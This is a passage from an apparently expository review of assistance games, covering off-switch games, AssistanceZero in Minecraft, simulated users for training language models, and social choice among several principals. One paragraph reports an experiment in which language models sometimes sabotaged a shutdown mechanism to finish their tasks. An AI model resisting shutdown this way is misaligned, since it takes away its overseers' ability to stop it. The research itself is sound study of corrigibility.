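*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the learning process to the game. The person first sends the robot a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The robot uses them to estimate her preferences and then decides whether to try a new recipe, ask her or do nothing. If she sometimes misjudges, the robot defers only when it is uncertain about her preferences, and uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that it will. If communicating itself lowers the payoff, a robot that is certain of her preferences never defers,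 even if she is perfectly rational.

They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of her preferences never deferred, while three robots that represented their uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't use machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty. The simulations illustrate their theorem but aren't independent evidence for it, because a robot with a single estimate has no uncertainty by construction. Their model assumes that both players know the correct prior, which they admit is unlikely in practice, so it doesn't address Carey's objection.

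### Putting shutdown first

Another approach is to make deference a goal in its own right, so that it doesn't depend on how uncertain the robot is, but this is hard to do. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. According to the theorem, a useful agent will often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed, and it will try to prevent or cause the press accordingly.

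The paper also describes a 2025 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who warned language models that starting their next task would trigger a shutdown. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so they could finish their work. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put instructions meant to take precedence. Nobody had designed these models as players in an assistance game, so the experiment doesn't test whether uncertainty about our preferences would have helped.

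Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions lexical priority, which means the robot considers its other goals only to choose between options that comply equally well with the instruction. Success at a task can then never make up for ignoring a shutdown command. They also argue that a robot should let people say that two options are incomparable. If Nora can't rank two options but has to choose, she may choose differently on different days. The robot will interpret this as irrationality, which weakens its reason to defer to her.

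Aran Nayebi develops the idea of strict priority further in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). His agent has five objectives: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, being truthful, limiting its side effects and doing its task. He weights them so that no gain on a later objective can outweigh a loss on an earlier one. He proves that this agent defers in the one-round game with private information. For longer tasks, he bounds the probability of a violation when the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly. But he proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever stop being corrigible.

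Nayebi's agent would keep deferring even after it had learned everything it could. But it still needs a correct definition of what counts as deferring and whom it should defer to. Without one, it would let the toddler control the car. This definition should be easier to specify than everything Nora cares about, but someone would again have to write part of the objective by hand.

Strict deference also has the drawback that Milli and colleagues identified. With Nora's second box, a robot that always waits loses about 0.5 if the chance of harm is 1/37, as the robot believes, but gains 2.8 if the chance is 20%. A designer who sees more than about a 15% chance that the true figure is 20% should make the robot wait, even though the robot calculates that acting is better.

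## Can assistance games be solved for realistic tasks?

Nora's kitchen has two possible tastes and three actions, so a few lines of arithmetic are enough to find the best assistant. Someone who wants help with a house or a computer program could have any of an enormous number of goals, which makes the game hard in two ways. First, the assistant has to plan over its beliefs. Before each action, it must consider what the person might do next, how that would change its belief about θ and what it should do then. Second, it needs an accurate human model.

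The first speed-up was in planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' coordinator had to search every rule that could link the person's taste to her action. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that this search is unnecessary. The person knows θ, so once the planner has a tentative plan for how the robot would respond to each of her actions, it can calculate her best action directly. It then searches only the robot's actions, which cuts the options at each step in Nora's kitchen from 27 to 3. In a cooking game with three possible recipes, this cut the solution time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory. The new method also allows for a person who makes mistakes, provided her choices depend on the values of her actions, as in the Boltzmann formula.

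These were still tiny problems. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, nobody had solved an assistance game with more than about 20 possible goals before their work in 2025.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues built their game on Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. A person and an assistant build a house together in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. The plan of the house is θ. The person sees it as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant has to infer it from what she builds, because the two can't talk. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans and over 20,000 actions, though most actions are impossible at any given moment. An action that brings the building one step closer to the plan gives both players a reward of 1, and one that takes it a step further away gives them −1.

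An assistant can give some kinds of help with little information about what the person wants. Once the person has outlined a foundation, the assistant can dig it out without knowing what will be built on it. It needs much more detail about the design to place the decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a human model, which leaves the assistant with a POMDP. They then trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when they lead to high reward. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. On its own, the human model completed 71% of a house using 200 placing and breaking actions, and with the assistant it completed 72% using 203.

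An assistant trained with PPO could easily build a house if it had the plan, but until it learns to predict the plan, it mostly puts blocks in the wrong places. Suppose a block has a 30% chance of belonging in a certain spot, and otherwise the spot should stay empty. Placing the block earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while doing nothing earns 0. The assistant therefore stops building before it learns what to build. The shared reward also includes the person's successes and mistakes, which the assistant barely affects, so it's hard to tell which of its own actions helped.

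The best PPO assistant built 7% of the house. To get that result, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded it only for its own actions and added a training signal for choosing the right type of block. They warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it might earn more reward by stopping the person from building and doing the work itself.

### Separating prediction from action

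Their solution, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the plan and then uses the prediction to decide what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can search this way because it knows what position each move leads to and what counts as winning. In an assistance game, the next situation depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on θ. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network that reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

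- **Policy:** how promising each of the assistant's actions looks.
- **Value:** how much reward to expect from here on.
- **Goal:** the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house.
- **Human action:** the probability of each action the person might take next.

To choose an action, the program runs many short simulations:

1. Pick an assistant action, favouring those that have done well in earlier simulations, those the policy recommends and those it has rarely tried.
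2. Draw a human action from the predicted probabilities.
3. Work out the resulting building, and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted plans.
4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a situation it hasn't visited before, and use the value output to estimate the reward from there.
5. Use the total to update the estimates for the actions along the way.

The program then favours the action it tried most often. If the network gives a 70% probability that a spot should hold stone and a 30% probability that it should stay empty, placing stone is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The assistant can therefore build the parts that are likely to be right and wait for more evidence about the rest.

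Training alternates between playing games with the human model and adjusting the network. Each adjustment brings the policy closer to the actions the search chose, the value estimate closer to the reward the pair earned, and the two predictions closer to the real plan and the person's real actions. The designers know the plan during training, so they can correct the goal prediction without waiting for rewards. The goal prediction tended to fit the most recent houses too closely, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for straying far from earlier predictions. Removing the penalty reduced the assistant's share of the building from 25% to 18% in a separate test.

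With the same human model as before, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house. The human model needed 158 actions instead of 200, and the pair completed 80% of the house instead of 71%. The assistant did just as well when it acted on the policy output alone, so it needs the search only during training.

### Eight models of a builder

To find a good human model, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions. In half of the sessions people built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. They then compared eight models. The prediction error below is the average negative log probability that a model gave to people's actions when they built alone, so lower is better.

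| Human model | Prediction error | House complete after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo sessions | 2.11 | 30% | 58% |
| Imitation, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 40% | 71% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation and planning, solo sessions | 2.18 | 66% | 82% |
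| Imitation and planning, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 74% | 92% |
| Imitation and planning, all sessions | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The PPO model chooses partly at random, approximating Boltzmann rationality, the most common human model in the field. It predicted people's actions least accurately, and after five minutes it had finished 96% of the house, while real people had finished 42%. The imitation models predicted well but built too slowly, because their small errors compounded. The last three models search ahead for reward, as AlphaZero does, but start from an imitation model's predictions of what a person would do. They predicted almost as well as pure imitation and built at about human speed, though Laidlaw and colleagues had tuned the balance between imitation and planning partly to match that speed.

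They also trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all eight. Combining imitation and planning produced the best assistants, and the two reward-maximising models produced the worst. These results come from only one game, but they suggest that Boltzmann rationality can be a poor basis for training an assistant, even where it makes the mathematics easy.

The researchers used the model in the last row before real people for the final assistant. This model needed 245 actions to build the house alone and 179 with the assistant, which built about 26% of the house. Two assistants trained by imitation saved it only four or five actions.

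### Tests with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the final assistant with sixteen people. Each person got a different house and built it once for practice, then four more times: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert, and with a human expert. The order of these four conditions varied between participants so that practice wouldn't favour one of them.

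Participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Participants particularly liked how it responded to corrections. In one session, it had built the walls one block too high, and when the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it started breaking the others. Nobody had programmed this behaviour; the assistant used the broken block to update its prediction of the plan, then acted on the new prediction.

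The study doesn't show that assistance games work better than RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test an RLHF assistant. They argue that RLHF is hard to apply here, since raters would have to judge single actions, such as whether moving left was better than moving up. The assistant they used for comparison was fairly weak. It was trained on thousands of simulated building sessions, but on only nine recordings of an expert helping.

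AssistanceZero also solves only part of the original game. It finds a best response to a fixed human model, and when that model plans ahead, its plans treat the assistant as standing still. The simulated builder therefore never plans actions to teach the assistant. Real people may try to teach it, and it has had little chance to learn how to interpret such actions.

### Learning to cooperate through repetition

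In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' repeated one-step game, both players learn. The researchers measure success by assistance regret:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the players earned).

"Best" here means best in hindsight, once all the person's preferences are known, and α is the guaranteed share, 1 − 1/e or about 63%. If the best pair would have earned 1,000 and the players earn 600, their regret is 632 − 600 = 32. Over T rounds, total regret grows at most roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Guaranteeing a tenfold reduction in that average takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code the person can use to announce a new policy for the assistant, 100 times as many rounds are enough.

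The number 1 − 1/e comes from the difficulty of choosing a good set of responses. Suppose Nora can ring one of two bells, and the robot brings a fixed tray for each. She has six equally common moods. Tray A suits moods 1 to 3, tray B suits moods 4 to 6, and tray C suits moods 2 to 5. A simple method adds one tray at a time, choosing whichever suits the most moods not yet covered. It picks C first and then A or B, which covers five moods, although A and B together would have covered all six.

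With k bells, each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible total. After k picks, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of that total is missing, never more than 1/e, or about 37%. Trying every combination would find the best one, but 100 trays and 20 bells allow about 5 × 10²⁰ combinations. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more elaborate method that relies on the same diminishing returns from each added response and reaches the 63% limit for efficient algorithms.

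The whole sequence of preferences must be fixed before play begins. This allows Nora to want iced coffee in summer and hot coffee in winter, but not to develop a taste for espresso because the robot keeps serving it. When the robot changes her preferences in this way, learning provably faces fundamental limits.

This algorithm has guarantees that AssistanceZero lacks, but it couldn't handle the Minecraft game. Its running time grows with the number of possible preferences, so the game's 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans would be too many, and it is designed for rounds that last only one step. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave longer tasks with a single hidden preference to future work.

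### Assistance games for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that developers could train chat assistants this way too. They outline the following game:

| Part of the game | In a chat |
|---|---|
| Reward parameter θ | A written description of a task |
| State | The conversation so far |
| Actions | The user's and the assistant's messages |
| Human model | A language model that knows the task and plays the user |
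| Reward | A second language model that knows the task and judges whether the assistant completed it |

Suppose the task description says that Nora owns a moka pot, but the simulated Nora asks only for a coffee recipe. The judge would mark down an assistant that confidently gave an espresso recipe, so training would favour asking what equipment she has.

Laidlaw and colleagues also expect less deception, because fooling the simulated user wouldn't fool a judge who knows the task. For programming, they suggest using a set of tests as θ and hiding some of them from the user, so that the assistant would have a reason to fix bugs the user hadn't noticed. But even a judge who knows what Nora wanted can be fooled if it can't tell whether the assistant did it.

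Several groups have tried parts of this recipe, usually without calling it an assistance game. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes two systems from 2025, SWEET-RL and UserRL, that train language models through conversations with simulated users. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) is close to the programming version. At each turn, its model either asks a question or submits code. The simulated user sees the full specification but doesn't volunteer information.

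*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares sources of reward for training a small Qwen model in conversations with simulated users. It scores the results against checklists of what each task required. Every version of the training helped, but rewards taken directly from the simulated user worked better than rewards from a separate judge and needed much less computation.

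The closest test is in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* by Dai, He and colleagues (2026). A simulated user starts with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy", when the hidden task is to buy a particular toy excavator. The assistant can talk to the user for up to 15 turns. It ranks 15 candidate tasks in response to a separate prompt, so a random guess would be right 7% of the time. Across 14 models, the average success rate was 22% for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for computer tasks. These figures may understate what the models can do, because Dai and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off or down as far as possible.

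For five products with more concrete requests, human assistants found the right one 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model. When the models read the human assistants' conversations, their median success rate rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models could draw the right conclusions from the answers to good questions, but they weren't asking those questions themselves.

Dai and colleagues then trained a Qwen model with nine billion parameters, using a reward that rose as the right product moved up the ranking and fell slightly with each turn.

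| Shopping, vague requests | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the right product | 15.2% | 19.6% | 23.6% |
| Is confident but wrong | 53.0% | 30.9% | 18.8% |

Training improved accuracy modestly. Its larger effect was to make the model less sure of its wrong answers. The model's uncertainty also fell less during a conversation than it had before training, so it may not have learned to ask much better questions. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of task. It stops once the assistant has identified the task, so it doesn't test whether the training reduces deception.

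Some evidence suggests that ordinary training can produce clarifying questions too. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) found that assistants asked them when appropriate 24% of the time on average, but the newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. But asking one question isn't always enough, and in Dai and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 typically committed to a task within about two turns.

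All this training depends on simulated users, so the human model is again a problem. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that language models trained as assistants are unrealistically cooperative and well organised when they play users, and that a model trained to imitate users behaves more like real ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that an assistant trained with a role-playing model may fail with real people, who skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get frustrated. Dai and colleagues checked their simulator against real users and found similar success rates, 42% and 41%. But those users already knew which product they wanted, so the check doesn't cover people who are still making up their minds.

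These experiments mostly use small models with openly available weights. They don't show whether any AI company trains its leading models as players in an assistance game.

### Training or deployment?

Rohin Shah, who led the 2020 comparison of assistance with reward learning, likes the framework but thinks it is more useful for deciding how AI systems should behave in deployment than for training them. A system has a person to learn from during deployment but not during most of training.

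Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal addresses this directly, since a simulated person can take part in every training conversation. Their Minecraft results show that the approach can work, at least in a game. An assistant trained only with a simulated builder later helped real people build houses it had never seen.

Shah's deeper objection would remain even with better simulators. Deep learning searches for a program that scores well on the training examples. Many programs could do so, and only some would work by staying uncertain about what people want and learning from what people do. Others might rely on rules of thumb that happen to suit the training tasks but fail elsewhere. Shah would be more enthusiastic about assistance games if advanced AI looked likely to come from explicit planning or search.

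AssistanceZero is partly such a system, because its designers can read its predictions about the plan and watch the search use them. But its policy output performs equally well without the search, and nobody has shown how AssistanceZero computes that output. A language model trained in the same kind of game may not contain a readable belief about the user. It might ask excellent questions in every training conversation and still not defer to people in a situation its training didn't cover.

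## How should an assistant serve several people who disagree?

Suppose a robot cooks one dinner for three flatmates, Nora, Omar and Priya. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies assistants that act for several people, called principals. Each principal has a private reward function, and the assistant tries to maximise a combination of these functions, usually their sum.

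When Nora lived alone, she had every reason to show the robot what she liked, because she and the robot earned the same reward. Now the robot aims for the highest total reward across the flatmates, while each flatmate wants a good dinner for themselves, so a flatmate may do better by misrepresenting their tastes.

### Whose scale?

Suppose the dinners are worth this much to each flatmate:

| | Curry | Pizza | Soup |
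|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Omar | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Priya | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **11** | **15** | **4** |

The robot should make pizza, but it has to estimate these numbers from behaviour, which doesn't determine their units. Under the Boltzmann formula, choices depend only on β times the values. If Priya's values were three times as large and her β a third as large, she would behave exactly as she does now, but curry would have the higher total, 23 to 21.

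A wrong β does little harm when the robot serves one person, because her ranking stays the same. With three people, a wrong β changes whose wishes count most. If Omar is careless when he presses buttons and the robot assumes that everyone is equally reliable, it will conclude that he doesn't care much about dinner.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's values in 1955. He assumed that:

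- each person's preferences over gambles are consistent enough to represent as maximising an expected value;
- the same is true of the planner, here the robot;
- everyone agrees on the probabilities;
- if everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the planner, and if everyone prefers one, so does the planner.

It follows that the planner must maximise a weighted sum,

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

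To see why, suppose each flatmate values a takeaway exactly halfway between curry and pizza. All three are then indifferent between the takeaway and a coin toss between curry and pizza, so the robot must be too. It must therefore also value the takeaway halfway between curry and pizza, as it does with a weighted sum. So the robot can't favour the takeaway for being fairer, even if the toss is certain to disappoint somebody.

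*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired. The theorem's assumption that people agree on probabilities is a bigger problem in practice. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the theorem fails if people have different beliefs about what will happen, as flatmates often do.

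The theorem also does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining a chooser who is equally likely to be any of the people affected. But equal weights have no meaning until someone chooses the units for each person's utility, and economists have long disagreed about whether anyone can. As *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts, Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning."

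Fickinger and colleagues choose the units by assuming that each person's values add up to the same total, as in the table, where everyone has ten points. This is simple, but it favours fussy eaters. Someone who would enjoy any dinner spreads her points fairly evenly, so she has little influence over which one the robot makes. According to *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), several rival versions of utilitarianism differ only in their implicit choice of unit. The designer of a shared assistant also has to choose a unit, and she can't work out which one to use by observing the flatmates.

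### Why it pays to exaggerate

Suppose the robot asks the flatmates to divide their ten points themselves. Nora and Omar answer honestly, but Priya gives all ten to curry. The reported totals are 15 for curry and 12 for pizza, so the robot makes curry. Priya gains 3, Nora loses 5 and Omar loses 2, and the true total falls from 15 to 11.

Priya can do the same thing through her behaviour. Suppose the robot learns how much chilli to use by averaging what people add when they cook. Nora adds 2 spoons, Omar adds 3 and Priya likes 4, so the average would be 3 if Priya added the amount she likes. If she adds 3 × 4 − 2 − 3 = 7 spoons instead, the average is 4, which is what she wants.

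In a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Critch and colleagues show that the same trick works against maximum-entropy IRL, because that method matches the average feature counts of all the demonstrations. A program can quickly compute the most useful misleading demonstration. They compare the trick to what happened to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters got it to make racist remarks in less than 24 hours, partly by feeding it extreme examples.

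A cleverer way of combining preferences can't fully solve the problem of people misreporting them to get their way. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that pick one winner when at least three options can win and people may rank the options in any order. Every such rule either lets someone gain by misreporting in some cases or is a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins.

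The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options, where a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. It also doesn't cover rules that use chance. The robot could draw a flatmate's name from a hat and cook that person's favourite, which would be worth (15 + 15 + 11)/3 ≈ 13.7 on average. Chance doesn't help much beyond this, because Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that every random rule safe from misreporting is a lottery over rules in which either one person chooses or only two options can win.

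*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these results to training on people's comparisons. The paper shows that one strategic rater can almost completely ruin the result of an existing method by exaggerating her interest in a feature that nobody cares about. But it also proves that, in the worst case, any method that never rewards misreporting achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total for k raters, which is a third for three flatmates and 0.1% for a thousand raters.

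They avoid this limit by restricting the problem. Their method estimates each rater's reward weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. In the chilli example, the median is 3 spoons whether Priya adds 4 or 7. Their guarantee holds only if the system can adjust every feature independently, which is plausible for chilli and salt but not for a choice between three fixed dinners.

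With enough raters and enough data, the method comes close to the best total while leaving raters little to gain from lying. But part of its error bound grows with the number of raters, so if that number doubles, each rater must answer about four times as many questions to keep that part the same. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, so if chilli made Omar ill and he added none, the robot would still add 2 spoons.

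### Making people live with their choices

Fickinger and colleagues study a bandit game, named after slot machines, in which people first choose for themselves and the robot then chooses for everyone. Each person knows what every option is worth to her. The robot sees what she picks but not how much she enjoys it.

Suppose that on another evening, Nora picks pizza and Omar picks curry. Soup is worth 5 to Priya, curry 4 and pizza 1. The robot will make the most popular dish and break ties at random. If Priya votes honestly for soup, there is a three-way tie, worth (5 + 4 + 1)/3 ≈ 3.3 to her. If she votes for curry, curry wins and she gets 4, so she should lie. But if she first has to eat what she picks, choosing curry over soup gives her 1 less from that meal and only about 0.7 more from the vote, so she should be honest.

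By this reasoning, in a vote between three people and three options, someone might gain by voting for her second favourite if it is worth more than a third of her total. The second paper reports that this is true of a third of possible preferences, falling to a ninth if people have to live with their pick once. (The first paper gives a smaller reduction, but the arithmetic of the three-way tie supports the second.)

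More turns make lying less attractive. The robot's final choice can't be worth more to Priya than her favourite, 5, and each misleading pick costs her at least 1. She therefore can't profit from more than five misleading picks, however well they work. In general, write R* for the value of her favourite, Δ for the gap between it and the next best option, and T for her number of turns. If

T > R* / ((1 − γ)Δ),

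then always being honest beats any plan in which she is honest less than a fraction γ of the time. With γ = 0.9, this takes just over 50 turns. If the robot counts only her most frequent pick, she would have to lie about half the time to mislead it, so just over 10 turns are enough.

These figures assume the robot chooses only once. If it cooked the same dish every day for a year, a successful lie would be worth up to 365 times as much, and Priya would need about 3,650 turns. In a grid-world simulation from the second paper, a strategic person became honest only when her own demonstration mattered about 100 times as much to her as the robot's later behaviour. When an assistant learns from a few demonstrations and then works for years, its later behaviour matters more to the person than the demonstrations do.

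People's choices can fail to reveal the best compromise, even when they choose honestly. Suppose one person values three dishes at 6, 4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 4 and 6. The middle dish has the highest total value, 8, but neither person picks it when their favourite is available. A robot that serves one person can learn her favourite by watching her choose, and then serve it. But if it serves both people and learns only their favourites, it may keep serving dishes with a lower total value indefinitely.

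Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose sharing control in a way that reveals people's full rankings:

1. In each round, every person picks an option. The robot carries it out only if that person hasn't already had it.
2. An option earns 1 point when someone picks it in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on.
3. At the end of each round, once everyone has picked, there is a small chance that the robot stops and chooses an option completely at random.
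4. If it reaches the end, it draws an option with probability proportional to its points.

Impatient people do best by picking their options in order of preference, since a repeat earns them nothing. The best possible total is provably at most about √(M log M) times this method's average total, up to a constant, where M is the number of options. A completely random choice can fall short of the best possible total by a factor of M.

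The guarantee covers the worst case, and the method can do poorly in ordinary cases. In the second paper's version, the robot chooses at random about half the time. For the dinners in the first table, its final choice is worth 10.8 on average, compared with 13.7 for drawing a name from a hat and 11 for the flatmates after Priya's successful lie. Both papers rely on proofs and simulations, so they don't show how real people would behave.

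### Voting

Voting rules use only rankings, so they don't need a common scale for people's preferences. But Arrow proved that with three or more options, no such rule can turn every set of individual rankings into a group ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, ignoring irrelevant options and avoiding a dictator. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains that Amartya Sen showed how this limit changes once we allow some comparisons between people.

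When standard reward models pool raters' comparisons, they behave much like the Borda count, which gives an option a point each time someone ranks it above another. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, identifies near-duplicate options as one of the main concerns. Suppose Nora and Omar prefer pizza to curry and Priya prefers curry, so pizza wins. If the robot instead offers pizza and three slightly different curries, which everyone ranks in the same order, pizza scores 6 and the best curry scores 7. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so the result can depend on how many versions the developers collected. Giving less weight to answers that have many near-duplicates helps, but someone has to decide which answers count as similar.

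Majority preferences can also be circular. Most people may prefer pizza to curry, curry to soup and soup to pizza. A maximal lottery picks an option at random, with the probabilities set so that no other option or lottery would beat it on average in a majority vote. If the three majorities are equally large, each dish has a one-in-three chance. If a majority prefers one dish to each of the others, that dish is always chosen.

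Nash learning from human feedback trains language models towards such lotteries. Halpern and colleagues report that it has the best worst-case guarantee of any method that uses a single Boltzmann-style comparison from each person. But the guarantee gets weaker as people become more reliable, because their mistakes reveal how much they care.

Asking each rater to make two comparisons instead of one can help distinguish indifference from strong disagreement. If each rater makes one comparison and half prefer answer A, the raters may all be indifferent, or they may be split into two camps with strong opposing views. With two comparisons, indifferent raters often contradict themselves, while raters with strong views rarely do. Under some conditions, this is enough to work out the whole distribution of preferences, so developers can choose to maximise something other than the total, such as how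 well the worst-off group does.

### Bargaining

The economist John Nash proposed choosing the option that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without an agreement. If no agreement means no dinner, worth 0 to each flatmate, the products are 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 for curry, 105 for pizza and 2 for soup. Nash's rule solves the problem of units, because tripling Priya's values triples all three products and pizza still wins.

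The result depends instead on each person's fallback. If Priya could cook herself something worth 4, she would refuse pizza, and the robot would make curry. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that designers have to specify these fallbacks but usually leave them implicit. It also shows that when people take turns making offers, more patient people have more bargaining power. So bargaining favours people with good alternatives and time to spare, who may not be those who most need help.

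Nor does it prevent lying. If Priya claims that pizza is worth nothing to her, its product is zero and curry wins.

### Separate assistants under common rules

The flatmates could instead each have their own robot and agree on some rules, such as who gets the kitchen when. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues for a much larger version of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people will ever agree on a single scale for comparing everyone's preferences. They also think no company or government has an incentive to build an AI that serves all of humanity impartially. They would rather have many assistants serve different people under negotiated norms that limit harm to others.

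This works well for dinner, where Priya's curry does Nora no harm, but it doesn't settle the temperature of a shared living room. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement is more dangerous when one person's AI can seriously harm others, but they expect people to agree on minimum standards more easily than on how to weigh everybody's interests. That seems plausible, though they don't test it. Separate assistants may also disagree about what counts as fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) warns that if they follow incompatible norms, they could fail to reach deals that would benefit everyone.

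A small number of people usually write the rules for an AI system and make the other decisions about its development. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the public should have a say throughout development, including in whether to build a system at all.

### What researchers have tried

The Collective Intelligence Project has tested "alignment assemblies", in which members of the public deliberate about AI. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) tested a method of producing a short list of statements, each meant to represent a fifth of the US population. Participants recruited online rated its statements higher than those on a simpler list. Even with the simpler list, 78 of 100 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The participants only rated statements, so the study doesn't test an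 assistant that acts for people who disagree.

Tests of shared assistants have mostly used simulated people. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, gave 26 language models requests from several fictional colleagues. Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when the requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94% to 87%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 86% to 62%. In a separate test, the best model found a meeting time that suited all the required attendees in 80% of cases. The models had fixed rules to follow, such as putting a chief executive's instructions above an engineer's, and Yang and colleagues leave weighing people's competing preferences to future work.

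## Can a machine tell a changed preference from a noisy one?

An assistant that serves one person can still face conflicting preferences, because that person's choices may change from day to day. Suppose Nora can take a noisy route to work, which takes 10 minutes, or a quiet one, which takes 15. She takes the quiet route 20 times in a row and then the noisy one 5 times. The algorithm by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues can follow preferences that vary, but it observes the reward after every round. A robot that observes only Nora's choices has to work out why they changed.

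### Five explanations for five trips

Suppose, as before, that quiet was originally worth 8 minutes to Nora and β is 0.5. The quiet route was then worth −7 to her and the noisy one −10, so she would have taken the quiet one 82% of the time.

| Explanation | What might have happened | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | She missed her turning five times | She gives different answers to the same question within a few minutes |
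| New context | Roadworks add 6 minutes to the quiet route | She goes back when the roadworks end |
| New information | She has heard, wrongly, that there are roadworks | She goes back when somebody corrects her |
| Time-inconsistent discounting | She now decides at the door instead of the night before, when the calmer afternoon she gets from a quiet trip feels worth only 2 minutes | She still picks the quiet route if asked the night before |
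| Changed values | Traffic bothers her less, so quiet is worth only 2 minutes | She keeps to the noisy route in the old conditions and says she no longer minds it |

Noise is the least likely explanation here. If her mistakes are independent, she would make five in a row about once in 5,000 times. The other four explanations fit the trips equally well because in each, the quiet route is worth −13 to her when she chooses, so she takes the noisy one 82% of the time. More trips under the same conditions won't help the robot choose between these four.

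The right help depends on which explanation is true. The robot should suggest the quiet route again once real roadworks end, correct a false rumour straight away, and stop suggesting the route if she no longer cares about quiet.

The robot could test the rumour by telling her that the road is clear. If she still takes the noisy route, that favours changed values over false information by 0.82 to 0.18, or about 4.5 to 1, and a second noisy trip raises this to about 20 to 1. This works only if she believes the robot. To test for discounting, asking her the night before is especially useful, because even unlimited data on a non-exponential discounter's behaviour can leave her preferences ambiguous.

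### Asking the same question twice

Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, describe psychology experiments that measure noise in people's choices by asking each question at least twice in every session, hidden among similar ones. They assume that a person's true preference doesn't change within a short session, so they count any reversal within a session as an error. Reversals between sessions can be errors or real changes.

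If a person gives the wrong answer with probability e, her two answers within a session differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Suppose they differ 18% of the time, which means that e is 10%. If her preferences never changed, answers from different sessions would also differ 18% of the time. Suppose they differ 34% of the time instead. When a true preference has changed, the two answers differ unless she makes exactly one error, so they differ 82% of the time. Write c for the share of preferences that have changed. Then

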